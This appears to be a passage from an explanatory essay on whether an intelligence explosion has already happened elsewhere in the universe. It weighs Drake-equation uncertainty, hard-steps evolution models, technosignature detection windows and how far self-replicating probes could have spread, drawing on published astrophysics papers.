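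The threshold for an intelligence explosion is higher, because some technological species may never have one. If a fraction *q* of them do, the expected number of explosions is *H* · *b* · *q*, and the break-even value of *b* rises by a factor of 1/*q*. If only one species in a thousand does, *b* must be a thousand times larger to break even.

The estimate also depends on which planets are counted. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, counted only planets in our past light cone and allowed for threats such as radiation from active galaxies. They estimated about 10^18 habitable Earths, several thousand times fewer than Frank and Sullivan's total.

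| Region | Planets | Value of *b* at which one species is expected | Value of *b* at which one explosion is expected, if *q* is 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, count by Frank and Sullivan | 6 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^−11 | 1.7 × 10^−8 |
| Observable universe, count by Frank and Sullivan | 4 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^−22 | 2.5 × 10^−19 |
| Our past light cone, count by Lapi and colleagues | 10^18 | 10^−18 | 10^−15 |

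We should expect an intelligence explosion in the Milky Way only if the odds per planet are better than about one in 60 million. For the past light cone, the odds per planet need only be better than one in a million billion.

These thresholds are very low, but the true odds could be even lower, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If a technological species requires ten independent events, each of which happens on one planet in 200, the chance of one arising on a given planet is about 10^−23, too low to expect even one in the observable universe. Frank and Sullivan treat *b* as unknown.

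### Ranges instead of guesses

The traditional tool for estimating the number of civilizations is the Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake. It multiplies seven factors to find *N*, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect now:

*N* = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

People usually put a best guess in for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how this misleads. Suppose nine unknown factors determine whether a star has a civilization, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Guessing 0.1 for all of them gives a product of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than 10^−43. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves 21% of the simulated galaxies empty. The average is still 100 civilizations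 per galaxy, because a few crowded galaxies make up for the many sparse ones.

For the real equation, they gave each factor a range that reflects what scientists know.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year in the Milky Way | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of those on which life starts | Practically 0 to 1 |
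| f_i | Fraction of those with intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The start of life is much more uncertain than any other factor. Sandberg and colleagues treat it as a random chemical event that happens at a rate *λ* per unit volume. On a planet with a volume *V* of suitable chemicals and an available time *t*, the probability that life starts is f_l = 1 − *e*^(−*λVt*). The time could vary by a factor of a thousand, and the volume by a factor of 10^20, depending on whether life can start anywhere in an ocean or only in thin films at special places. The rate is even more uncertain. If a long molecule had to come together by chance, the waiting time would grow exponentially with its length, and nobody knows how long the first self-copying molecule had to be or whether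 a chemical shortcut exists. Sandberg and colleagues therefore let *λVt* vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, around a median of one origin of life per planet.

The estimated number of civilizations in the Milky Way has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. The estimated chance that we are alone is 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that nobody has detected another civilization raises these estimates to between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on which failed search one counts and what one assumes a civilization would do.

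Ćirković and others object that life on Earth began soon after the planet became habitable, within 200 to 800 million years by current estimates, which suggests that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a selection effect weakens this evidence. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve after life begins, a planet where life started late would run out of time before intelligence evolved. Observers would therefore find that life began early on their own planet even if most planets never had life.

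The 38% is not a measurement and depends heavily on the chosen standard deviation. The median is one origin of life per planet, so life is common in half of the distribution, and the standard deviation largely determines how much of the other half corresponds to an empty universe. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, an empty observable universe would be very unlikely. The calculation does show that present knowledge doesn't rule out an empty universe, which undermines the claim that other civilizations must exist.

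The 52% and 38% also refer to civilizations that exist now, but an earlier singularity might have happened to a species that no longer exists. Applying the paper's ranges for f_l, f_i and f_c to Frank and Sullivan's planet counts gives about a 35% chance that the expected number of other technological species that have ever existed in the observable universe is below one. If only one species in a thousand has an intelligence explosion, the chance that the expected number of explosions is below one is about 37%. For the Milky Way, the figures are 43% and 46%. The factor of a thousand changes the results little because the chance of life originating is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. Whether a singularity has happened elsewhere therefore depends far more on the origin of life than on how often computers lead to superintelligence.

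*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* finds that AI dominates nearly every simulated universe, but the same uncertainty affects this result. De Visscher, the paper's author, used a much narrower range for the odds of life starting because he considers models that imply an otherwise empty universe untestable. When he tried much lower odds, about 70% of the simulated universes were empty and AI dominated only 25%. A possibility that is hard to test may still be true, so AI's dominance in the main result mostly reflects his choice of range.

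### Whether our own existence counts as evidence

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that estimates of the number of civilizations should take into account the one technological species known to exist. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is *n*, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*n*). This falls below 5% when *n* is less than 0.051, so they reject all lower values at 95% confidence. In their rerun of Sandberg and colleagues' analysis, including humanity reduces the chance that *n* is below one from 26% to 2.4%. The corresponding chance for the Milky Way drops only from 48% to 32%.

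(Their rerun starts from 26% rather than 38%, apparently because they measured the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms instead of powers of ten. This makes the range for the start of life less than half as wide, but has little effect on the final 2.4%.)

Baak and Snoek reject an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter held that we can learn nothing from our existence about how easily life starts, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had started. Following the astronomer Daniel Whitmire, they reply that we should judge evidence by how probable it was beforehand. Ten heads in a row, for example, are evidence that a coin is unfair even after the tosses are over.

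The comparison with a coin is imperfect because a person who tosses a coin can see it land either way, but nobody can observe a universe in which no observers evolved. The universe may also be much larger than the part we can see. If it is large enough, technological species will appear in some places even at very low odds, and each will find no civilization but itself in its observable region, as we do. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from such selection effects, and the choice between 38% and 2.4% depends largely on that dispute.

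Even if Baak and Snoek are right, their figures support the claim that a singularity happened within our reach less strongly than they appear to. They take an *n* above one to mean that we are not alone, but when *n* is exactly one, the chance that a second civilization exists is only 42%. Any second civilization could also be billions of light years away.

### Hard steps

Carter also argued that the timing of human evolution shows intelligent life to be rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning before criticizing it. Humans appeared when the Earth was almost five billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why biological evolution and the burning of a star should take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much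 faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. He favored the view that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it before their star dies, often late in the star's life.

He attributed the long wait to hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each one exceeds the planet's habitable life. If a technological species requires *n* of them in sequence, the chance that all have occurred by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. On planets where they all occur within the habitable life *T*, the last one occurs on average at *T* · *n*/(*n* + 1), which is halfway through for one step, two thirds of the way for two and five sixths for five.

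Carter settled on one or two steps and suggested the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Other writers have proposed more steps, partly because the Earth may become unsuitable for plants long before the Sun dies. By that measure, humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through the available time. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. They are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, which fits the model's prediction of roughly even spacing.

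Other technological species could have arisen even if each had to pass several hard steps. If each of the *n* steps has the same expected waiting time *W*, and *W* is much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime *T*, the planet's chance of completing all of them is about (*T*/*W*)^*n*/*n*!. With five steps that each take ten habitable lifetimes on average, the chance is about one in 12 million. By Frank and Sullivan's planet count, the Milky Way would still have produced about 5,000 technological species if all its planets had already had their full habitable time. The expected number falls to one for the Galaxy when each step takes about 55 habitable lifetimes on average, and to one for the observable universe when each takes about 8,000.

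We can't tell from Earth's history which of these cases is true, because planets that succeed do so on nearly the same schedule whether each step takes ten lifetimes or 8,000. Someone who accepts Carter's argument can therefore believe that thousands of technological species arose in the Milky Way before us, or that none arose in the observable universe.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there are any hard steps. A transition is thought improbable mainly because it seems to have happened only once, but they offer other explanations for that. Some transitions may have happened several times, with all but one line dying out and leaving no recognizable fossils. For example, complex cells gained the ability to photosynthesize by absorbing bacteria at least twice, though biologists long believed it had happened only once. The second known case occurred about 100 million years ago in an amoeba called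 *Paulinella*. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, paleontologists would almost certainly have missed the event. In other cases, the first organisms to make a transition may have taken over the niche and kept rivals from evolving. They may even have destroyed the conditions that made the transition possible, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen, in which life probably could not start again.

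Oxygen levels also explain why humans came late. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and fire needs more still. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history to date had passed. No species like ours could have lived here earlier, even if evolution could easily have produced one. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for them.

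This answers Carter's question about biology but raises a similar one about geology. It isn't clear why oxygen should take billions of years to build up on a planet, rather than 100 million or 100 billion, when the planet's star also happens to last for billions of years. If most planets need far longer than their stars last, the rise of oxygen is itself a hard step, and technological species are rare after all. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to have refuted Carter. Their best reply is that the Earth may have been slow. Planets with a different size, composition or orbit might build up oxygen much sooner, and a species on such a planet could have a long head start on us even if the planet were no older than ours.

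*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that their criticism has reduced the impact of the "grabby aliens" model of expanding civilizations, which relies on an assumption about how evolution proceeds. But neither side has data from a second planet with life.

Telescopes may eventually provide evidence about which steps toward a technological species are hard. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by living things should be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like the one microbes produced on the early Earth, and very few should have oxygen. Finding many oxygen-rich atmospheres that only life could explain would rule out both as hard steps. It would also greatly raise the odds of an earlier technological species, although the steps from microbes to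 animals and from animals to a technological species could still be hard.

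## How long would the transition last, and how long could we see it?

An earlier technological species supports the argument only if its machines have already become superintelligent. A head start of hundreds of millions of years would have been plenty of time for that. We would be much less likely to see the transition in progress, because it takes up so little of a civilization's history.

### The timescales

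Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion from start to finish, so any figure for its length is an assumption. The growth equation gave runaway growth in 4 to 10 years. In a society that started a hundred times more slowly, it would take 400 to 1,000 years. Dick allowed about a thousand years for machines to take over a civilization's thinking. The range "years to millennia" covers all of these cases.

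| Process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (assumed) | Years to millennia |
| Spread across the Milky Way by probes or settlers | About 1 million to 100 million years |
| Head start of an earlier civilization | Up to billions of years |

For comparison, *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) divides Earth's history into roughly 500 million years without life, four billion years of primitive life, and one million years of intelligent life.

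The argument therefore doesn't need a fast transition. Even one that took a million years would almost always be over by now. If it took 100 million years, 98% of the species that had appeared at a steady rate over the last five billion years would have finished it, provided that they survived. The speed of the transition hardly affects whether a singularity has already happened elsewhere, but it does affect our chance of seeing one.

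### The chance of catching one in progress

Suppose the Milky Way has had 10,000 intelligence explosions, spread evenly over five billion years, and that each was visible for 100 years. One would begin every 500,000 years on average, and the expected number in progress at any moment would be

10,000 × 100 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.0002

Even with perfect instruments trained on every star, we would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of finding an explosion under way. Light travel time delays our view of each explosion by up to 100,000 years or so, but it doesn't change this chance if explosions happen at a steady rate, because their light then also arrives at a steady rate. Watching continuously for 65 years, roughly the time since the first SETI experiment, would raise the chance of seeing some part of an explosion to only about one in 3,000.

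A slow explosion would be far easier to catch. If each of the 10,000 stayed visible for a million years, we should expect two in progress now. It is therefore harder to explain why we have seen none if explosions are slow, unless they are also faint.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, apply the same reasoning to any sign of technology. We can see a sign only if its first light has reached us and its last light has not yet passed us. If each sign lasted a thousand years, about ten million would have had to appear within 1,000 light years of Earth over the Galaxy's history for us to expect to see one today. That is roughly one for every star system in the region. If each lasted a million years, 10,000 would be enough, and if each lasted a billion, ten would.

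Balbi and Ćirković also simulated a million signs with random starting dates and durations of up to a billion years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Nearly all of those that could be visible from Earth today had durations of a million years or more, and their median age was over 100 million years. This result depends on the assumption that such durable signs exist. Balbi and Ćirković acknowledge that there may be none, in which case we would probably see nothing.

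All these estimates assume that civilizations appear at a fairly steady rate. Ćirković describes a possible exception in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*. Gamma-ray bursts, explosions that can irradiate large parts of a galaxy, may have prevented complex life until they became rare enough. In that case, most civilizations would be about as old as ours. If the change came a billion years ago, as in his example, averaging over the Galaxy's whole history underestimates the number of civilizations we could communicate with by a factor of about twelve.

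The 10,000 explosions would have to be very close together in time for a 100-year transition to be easy to observe. Even if they all happened within the last 100 million years, the expected number in progress now would be only 0.01. It would reach one only if they all happened within the last million years, and then none of those civilizations would have the enormous head start that most versions of the argument rely on.

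A brief event can also be easy to find if it is bright enough. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that giants make up fewer than 1% of stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye. Supernovae occur only about twice a century in a galaxy like ours, yet astronomers detect thousands a year because supernovae are visible at immense distances. He suggests that the first civilization we detect may likewise be unusually loud, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

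The volume of space in which we can detect a source grows as its brightness to the power 3/2. If civilizations are loud for one millionth of their lives, most of the civilizations we detect will be in their loud phase when that phase is more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet one. In Kipping's simple model, a civilization that goes loud for four days in a 10,000-year history would have to release about 1% of its lifetime energy in those four days to reach that threshold.

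An intelligence explosion that lasted 100 years in a history of 100 million would also take up one millionth of the time. If it were bright enough to see from other galaxies, the odds of seeing one would improve, since 5,000 galaxies with the same history as our hypothetical Milky Way would contain about one explosion in progress. But it isn't clear why an intelligence explosion would be bright only briefly. Kipping's example of a loud phase is a global nuclear war, which uses up its energy and stops. A civilization that has just become far more capable would more plausibly increase its power use and keep it high, so its later history would be easier to see than the transition.

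A signal may also have already passed us unnoticed. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, calculates what such missed signals would imply about our chances of detecting one now. Signals from within a few hundred light years would be readily detectable today only if we had missed an implausibly large number since the first SETI experiment, in some cases more than the number of habitable planets in that region. The exceptions are if transmitters cluster near the Earth or have recently become much more common. Otherwise the best prospects are several thousand light years away, and Grimaldi expects only a few detectable signals even there.

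### The detection window

Even if mature machine civilizations are hard to see, the species that built them might have been visible first. A Centauri Dreams post raises this objection to the physicist Frank Wilczek's idea that advanced machine minds may be small and inconspicuous. It asks whether biological societies would leave detectable traces before AI replaces them, or whether that happens in a "cosmic blink of an eye".

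The astronomer Michael Garrett estimates the length of that blink in *Blink and you'll miss it*. He represents a civilization's overall level of technology by a single number, *K*, which grows exponentially:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ · *e*^(*at*)

*K*₀ is the level at the start and *a* is the rate of growth. Our instruments can detect only technologies between a lower level, *K*min, and an upper level, *K*max. Below *K*min, signals are too weak to cross interstellar space. Above *K*max, the civilization uses physical principles or channels that we don't know how to observe. It reaches the lower level at time (1/*a*) · ln(*K*min/*K*₀) and the upper level at time (1/*a*) · ln(*K*max/*K*₀). The difference between the two is the detection window:

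(1/*a*) · ln(*K*max/*K*min)

The rate *a* equals ln 2 divided by the time technology takes to double. Garrett assumes a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes 20 doublings, so the window is 20 doubling times. His longest doubling time, 100 years, comes from the designer Buckminster Fuller's estimate of how quickly human knowledge grew until about 1900. Fuller thought the doubling time had fallen to 25 years by about 1950.

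| Doubling time | Rate *a* per year | Detection window | Expected number of detectable civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | About 20 years | 0.2 |

The millionfold range is a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. A range of 10^15 would require 50 doublings instead of 20, making each window only two and a half times as long. The growth rate matters much more. Garrett (2026) notes in *SETI's blind spot* that the formula treats this rate as constant, so an average must be used when it varies. The rate would rise in an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling took 25 years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings would take about 220 years instead of 500.

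The last column of the table uses a version of the Drake equation that replaces the lifetime of a civilization with the detection window. *Blink and you'll miss it* multiplies 0.1 new habitable planets a year by a 0.1 chance that life, intelligence and technology all appear on such a planet. The number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way is then about 0.01 times the window in years, or 1 to 2 for a window of 100 to 200 years. The other values in the column use the same factor of 0.01.

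The second 0.1 is very optimistic, and Garrett says biologists suggest much smaller values. With 0.1, a new technological species appears in the Galaxy every century, or 50 million in five billion years. This is 5,000 times as many as in the example with 10,000 explosions, so a 100-year window gives an expected number of 1 here and 0.0002 there. With lower odds for life, the Galaxy would look empty even if every window lasted 2,000 years, and we wouldn't need short windows to explain the silence.

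The formula also implies that a search will favor slow civilizations. If equal numbers of species had doubling times of 100 years and one year, we could detect a hundred times as many of the slow ones at any given moment. The first civilization we find by its radio signals may therefore be one that never had an intelligence explosion.

Carl Sagan proposed a similar limit half a century earlier. In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), he placed a "communication horizon" about 1,000 years in our future. He thought civilizations beyond it would have technologies and know laws of nature inaccessible to us, and would probably have little interest in talking to us. Using other rough estimates of the time, he concluded that only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's technical civilizations was within our reach, and that the nearest was some 10,000 light years away.

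A 1,000-year horizon gives this fraction if civilizations last ten million years on average. In Garrett's model, that horizon corresponds to a doubling time of 50 years. Sagan allowed that a very small fraction of advanced societies might use antique methods to contact beginners like us, and he suggested looking for them in nearby galaxies.

### If growth levels off

Exponential growth can't continue forever. Individual technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast at first and then leveling off. Garrett argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so the total can still grow exponentially until it reaches physical limits. He expects AI to speed up this replacement, but accepts that the cost of new infrastructure, a ban on some technology or a disaster could each interrupt growth and lengthen the window.

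A civilization whose growth plateaus below *K*max stays detectable for as long as it lasts, which could be millions of years, while one that plateaus above *K*max remains undetectable. The detection window is short only if growth carries a civilization past *K*max without a long pause.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, thinks that technology everywhere levels off not very far above ours, well short of using a star's whole output. If civilizations typically last much longer than the few centuries for which humans have had advanced technology, nearly all of them would be at that level. He roughly guesses that the Galaxy has 100,000 of them. He thinks we have not noticed them because their signals are weak and they have no reason to run a powerful beacon for millions of years. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, could help test this, since it might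 be able to detect a civilization like ours up to about 650 light years away.

Corbet's evidence that technology is slowing down includes the slower progress of computer chips and a study that found new papers and patents less disruptive than older ones. Both describe a few decades on one planet. AI research, however, has sped up, at least by the figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Corbet also doubts that a technological singularity will happen, and thinks one would change the virtual world much more than the physical one. His explanation of the silence therefore gives little support to the claim that a singularity has already happened elsewhere.

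### What remains visible afterwards

The upper limit *K*max needs the most defending, because it assumes that technology becomes invisible once it is advanced enough. Garrett's best evidence is the Earth's own radio output. From about 1930 to 1990, most of it came from a few powerful transmitters broadcasting on narrow frequency bands. Since then, people have switched to huge numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over wide bands. Most radio searches still look for narrowband signals, so they would be poorly suited to finding a civilization like ours is today.

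But the Earth still emits radio signals into space. Simulations that Garrett cites suggest that a sensitive enough receiver at another star could pick up the combined emission of our mobile networks and radar. The upper limit therefore depends partly on what we choose to look for, and better telescopes would raise it.

Some signs of technology may have no upper limit. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out that the power a civilization might control ranges over more than 20 orders of magnitude, from humanity's present supply to the light of a whole galaxy. The more power a civilization uses, the more waste heat there is to detect.

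Garrett's own equation can be used to estimate how long a civilization would be hard to find after its radio window closed. Corbet puts humanity at 0.72 on a version of the Kardashev scale where each full step is a factor of ten billion in power. Reaching Type II, the power of a whole star, would take us about 43 doublings. If power use doubled every five years along with technology, a civilization that started at our level would become a Type II in a little over 200 years. Its radio window would have closed after 100 years, so it would be hard to find for only about another century. This is essentially Kurzweil's objection about large-scale engineering.

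A defender of the short window can reply that power use need not grow as fast as technology improves. Corbet notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, a period in which computers improved enormously. If intelligence can keep growing on a modest supply of power, the window may close for good. The explanation then depends on an assumption about energy as well as on fast growth.

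Objects can also outlast the phase that produced them. Wright and colleagues estimate that solar collectors on an airless moon might remain recognizable in its reflected light for hundreds of millions of years, even if their builders had died out. Garrett accepts that automatic beacons could run for millennia after their makers moved on to other methods, but he thinks we might have expected to detect them already.

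The longer a beacon runs, the more energy it uses. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) concludes that long-lived signals of this kind should be less common than short-lived ones. This limit does not apply to a derelict structure that needs no power.

Even a few durable traces would raise the odds of one being visible today. If there were 50 million civilizations, Garrett's optimistic figure, and only one in 10,000 left a trace detectable for a million years, we should expect one to be visible at any time. If there were 10,000 intelligence explosions and one in ten left a trace detectable for 100 million years, we should expect 20 to be visible today. Balbi and Ćirković found something similar with a model in which half of all signs last less than about 800 years, but the few that survive their early dangers can last a very long time. In that model, about 30,000 signs would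 have to appear within 1,000 light years over the Galaxy's history for one to be visible now, compared with ten million if they all lasted a thousand years.

Garrett recommends looking for signs that last much longer than the detection window, such as waste heat from large structures and unexplained dimming of stars. This is good advice, but these longer-lasting signs limit how much his model can explain, because a short window can account for a lack of radio signals but not for a lack of waste heat.

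## How far could a self-spreading machine civilization have reached by now?

Even if our telescopes can't detect a civilization, we could still discover it if its machines came here. Whether they could have reached us by now depends on how fast they travel and copy themselves, and on how long ago they set out. There has been ample time to cross the Milky Way. In the last fifteen years, several researchers have extended the calculation to other galaxies, where the speed of travel matters much more.

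### Crossing the Milky Way

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, treated the lack of visitors as an observation that any theory of extraterrestrials has to explain. He imagined living settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), they could spread through the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, or two million at most if they paused to found colonies. Hart concluded that no other technological civilization had ever existed in the Galaxy.

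In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler considered colonization by machines instead of living settlers. Ornstein (1982) pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that this avoids the expense of keeping crews alive and the risk that they die on the way. Tipler borrowed the idea of self-replicating machines from John von Neumann. He thought such machines could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, with rockets no better than those of his day.

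A chain of probes traveling at a tenth of light speed would take one million years to cross 100,000 light years without stopping. If the probes stopped for 500 years every 10 light years, the 10,000 stops would add five million years. A civilization with a head start of a hundred million years could still have made this six-million-year crossing many times.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in the early 1980s that filling the Galaxy could take longer than its present age, because only civilizations with slow population growth last long, and slow growth gives them little reason to settle other stars. Their argument applies better to living settlers than to machines, which can copy themselves on arrival whether or not their home planet is crowded.

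### Settlement that stalls or leaves gaps

Spread might also stop because suitable stars are too far apart. In Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, the main quantity is the number of suitable systems in a cube whose side is the range of a ship:

*η* = *f*ₛ · *ρ* · *d*³

Here *f*ₛ is the fraction of star systems that the settlers can use, *ρ* is the density of stars and *d* is the range. If the stars stood still, settlers could spread from star to star through the whole region only when *η* was above about 0.88. Near the Sun, that requires about 38% of systems to be usable if the range is 10 light years, and 5% if it is 20 light years.

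Stars in the Sun's neighborhood, however, drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, and a settled star carries its settlers along until another usable system comes within range. The fastest stars would spread a civilization across the Galaxy in at most 300 million years, even if its ships were slow or had a very short range. The stars behind the front would also fill up in time. Growing from one system to 100 billion takes only about 36 doublings, so ten billion years is enough if the number of settled systems doubles at least once every 270 million years.

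Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues still find a way to leave the Earth unvisited, which is to let settlements die. If a settlement lasts for a time *T*ₛ on average and founds a new one every *T*ₗ, the settled fraction of usable systems levels off at

*X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ

If 3% of systems are usable, settlements last a million years and ships have a range of 10 light years, then by this formula about 65% of the usable systems are settled at any time. Even so, there is around a 10% chance that a given system has gone a million years without settlers. In one simulation, settlements survived only in small clusters whose members kept resettling one another, and a randomly chosen system had an 89% chance of being left alone for a million years.

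These gaps are temporary. In the 10% example, the chance of ten million years without settlers is 10% to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The Earth has been habitable for billions of years, so settlers would almost certainly have come at some point, and their traces must have disappeared. That is plausible for a short settlement in the distant past, because the geological record would almost certainly not preserve 10,000 years of occupation from four billion years ago.

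Machines would leave fewer gaps than living settlers. They need raw material and energy, which nearly every star system has, so *f*ₛ could be close to 1. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* likewise argues that uneven habitability matters greatly to a species looking for a home but probably little to a probe. By the formula for *X*, machines would leave half of their usable systems empty only if the average outpost failed after founding two others.

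In the Milky Way, the main question is whether anyone ever released such machines. If the Galaxy has had 10,000 intelligence explosions, and each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to probes that spread, the chance that none did is about one in 22,000. So if singularities were common in the Galaxy, either they almost never lead to such probes, or the probes are here and we have not noticed them.

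### From one galaxy to the next

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilization that can cross its own galaxy can also reach others, and that the main difference is a longer wait. A probe coasts between galaxies without using energy, and if its contents can survive dormant for thousands of years, they can probably survive for millions.

"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a project that humans could attempt in the future, using only methods that known physics allows. It begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power automatic mines, which throw material into space, where factories turn it into more solar collectors. If each batch takes five years to process, the mining consumes the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson sphere, a swarm that captures most of the Sun's light. Electromagnetic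 guns or lasers then launch the probes, which carry only the fuel they need to brake.

The payload is a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build everything else from what it finds there. Its small mass keeps the energy needed to launch it low.

| Braking method | Cruising speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Launch energy, in time at full output of the swarm |
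|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

With a 500-tonne payload instead, the launch would use about 900 to 11,000 years of the swarm's output. That is a large demand on one star, but a short time compared with the journey.

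The design sends probes straight to their final galaxies instead of hopping from one to the next, so two or three generations of machines could reach every star within range. The same calculation run backwards gives the number of galaxies from which such probes could have reached us, which is 2.6 million if they launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light and 388 million if they launched five billion years ago at 0.99*c*.

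These numbers make it harder to explain the silence by luck, because probes from millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach us. If one galaxy in a thousand has produced a spreading civilization, ours could easily have produced none, but probes from other galaxies should still be here.

### Braking, dust and copying errors

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. The braking problem comes from the rocket equation, which for speeds close to that of light is

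Δ*v* = *c* · tanh[(*w*/*c*) · ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

Here Δ*v* is the change in speed, *w* the effective exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass before braking and *m*₁ the mass afterwards. Because the mass ratio is inside a logarithm, a modest increase in speed requires an enormous increase in fuel. A fission rocket needs an initial mass of 31 tonnes to bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light. From 0.99*c*, it would need an initial mass greater than Jupiter's.

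Small losses of efficiency increase the fuel needed just as sharply. The calculation assumes that the rocket gets 90% of the energy available from fission. With half that efficiency, the 31 tonnes become about 9,600. A civilization could carry less fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the magnetic field of the target galaxy. A probe coasting to a very distant galaxy also needs less braking, because the expansion of the universe reduces its speed on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg leave both effects out of their main design, so a civilization that could use either would need less fuel than they calculate.

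At 0.99*c*, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. The design assumes that probes can survive anything smaller, and that each presents an area of only one square centimetre to the dust. If *ρ*_d is the density of dangerous grains, *A* the area and *D* the distance, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = *e*^(*ρ*_d · *A* · *D*)

For the most distant reachable galaxies, this comes to about 31 probes each, rounded up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so with ten times as many dangerous grains, each of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes.

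Armstrong and Sandberg say that such a density would make it problematic to travel outside the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. This seems too pessimistic, because by their own formula, reaching a galaxy more than a billion light years away, a tenth as far as the most distant ones, would take only about 31 probes.

Shorter hops reduce the danger further. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, tested spreading by such hops on the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of the universe. No hop was longer than 60 million light years, but the route to an average galaxy was only about 1% longer than a straight line. About 86% of Armstrong and Sandberg's small probes would survive a hop of 60 million light years, even with ten times the expected dust.

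Larger probes would be hit more often. At 0.99*c*, an unshielded probe with an area of one square metre would be expected to take about 34,000 dangerous hits on the longest journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that 500-tonne probes would be shielded well enough to need no more spares than small ones, but they call this assumption arbitrary. The case for travel at nearly the speed of light therefore depends on very small payloads or very good shields.

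Self-replicating machines might accumulate copying errors over many generations until they stop working or behave in ways their makers never intended. Some critics expect populations of probes to evolve, with some probes preying on others.

A fault that stops one machine doesn't stop the spread, because the population keeps growing as long as each probe leaves more than one working copy on average. If each probe builds ten copies, eight of them can fail and the population will still grow. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data for the artificial intelligence and its blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams, even at the storage density of DNA, so a probe could carry several sets and compare them for errors. Their direct launches also leave little time for evolution, since a lineage goes through two or three generations instead of thousands.

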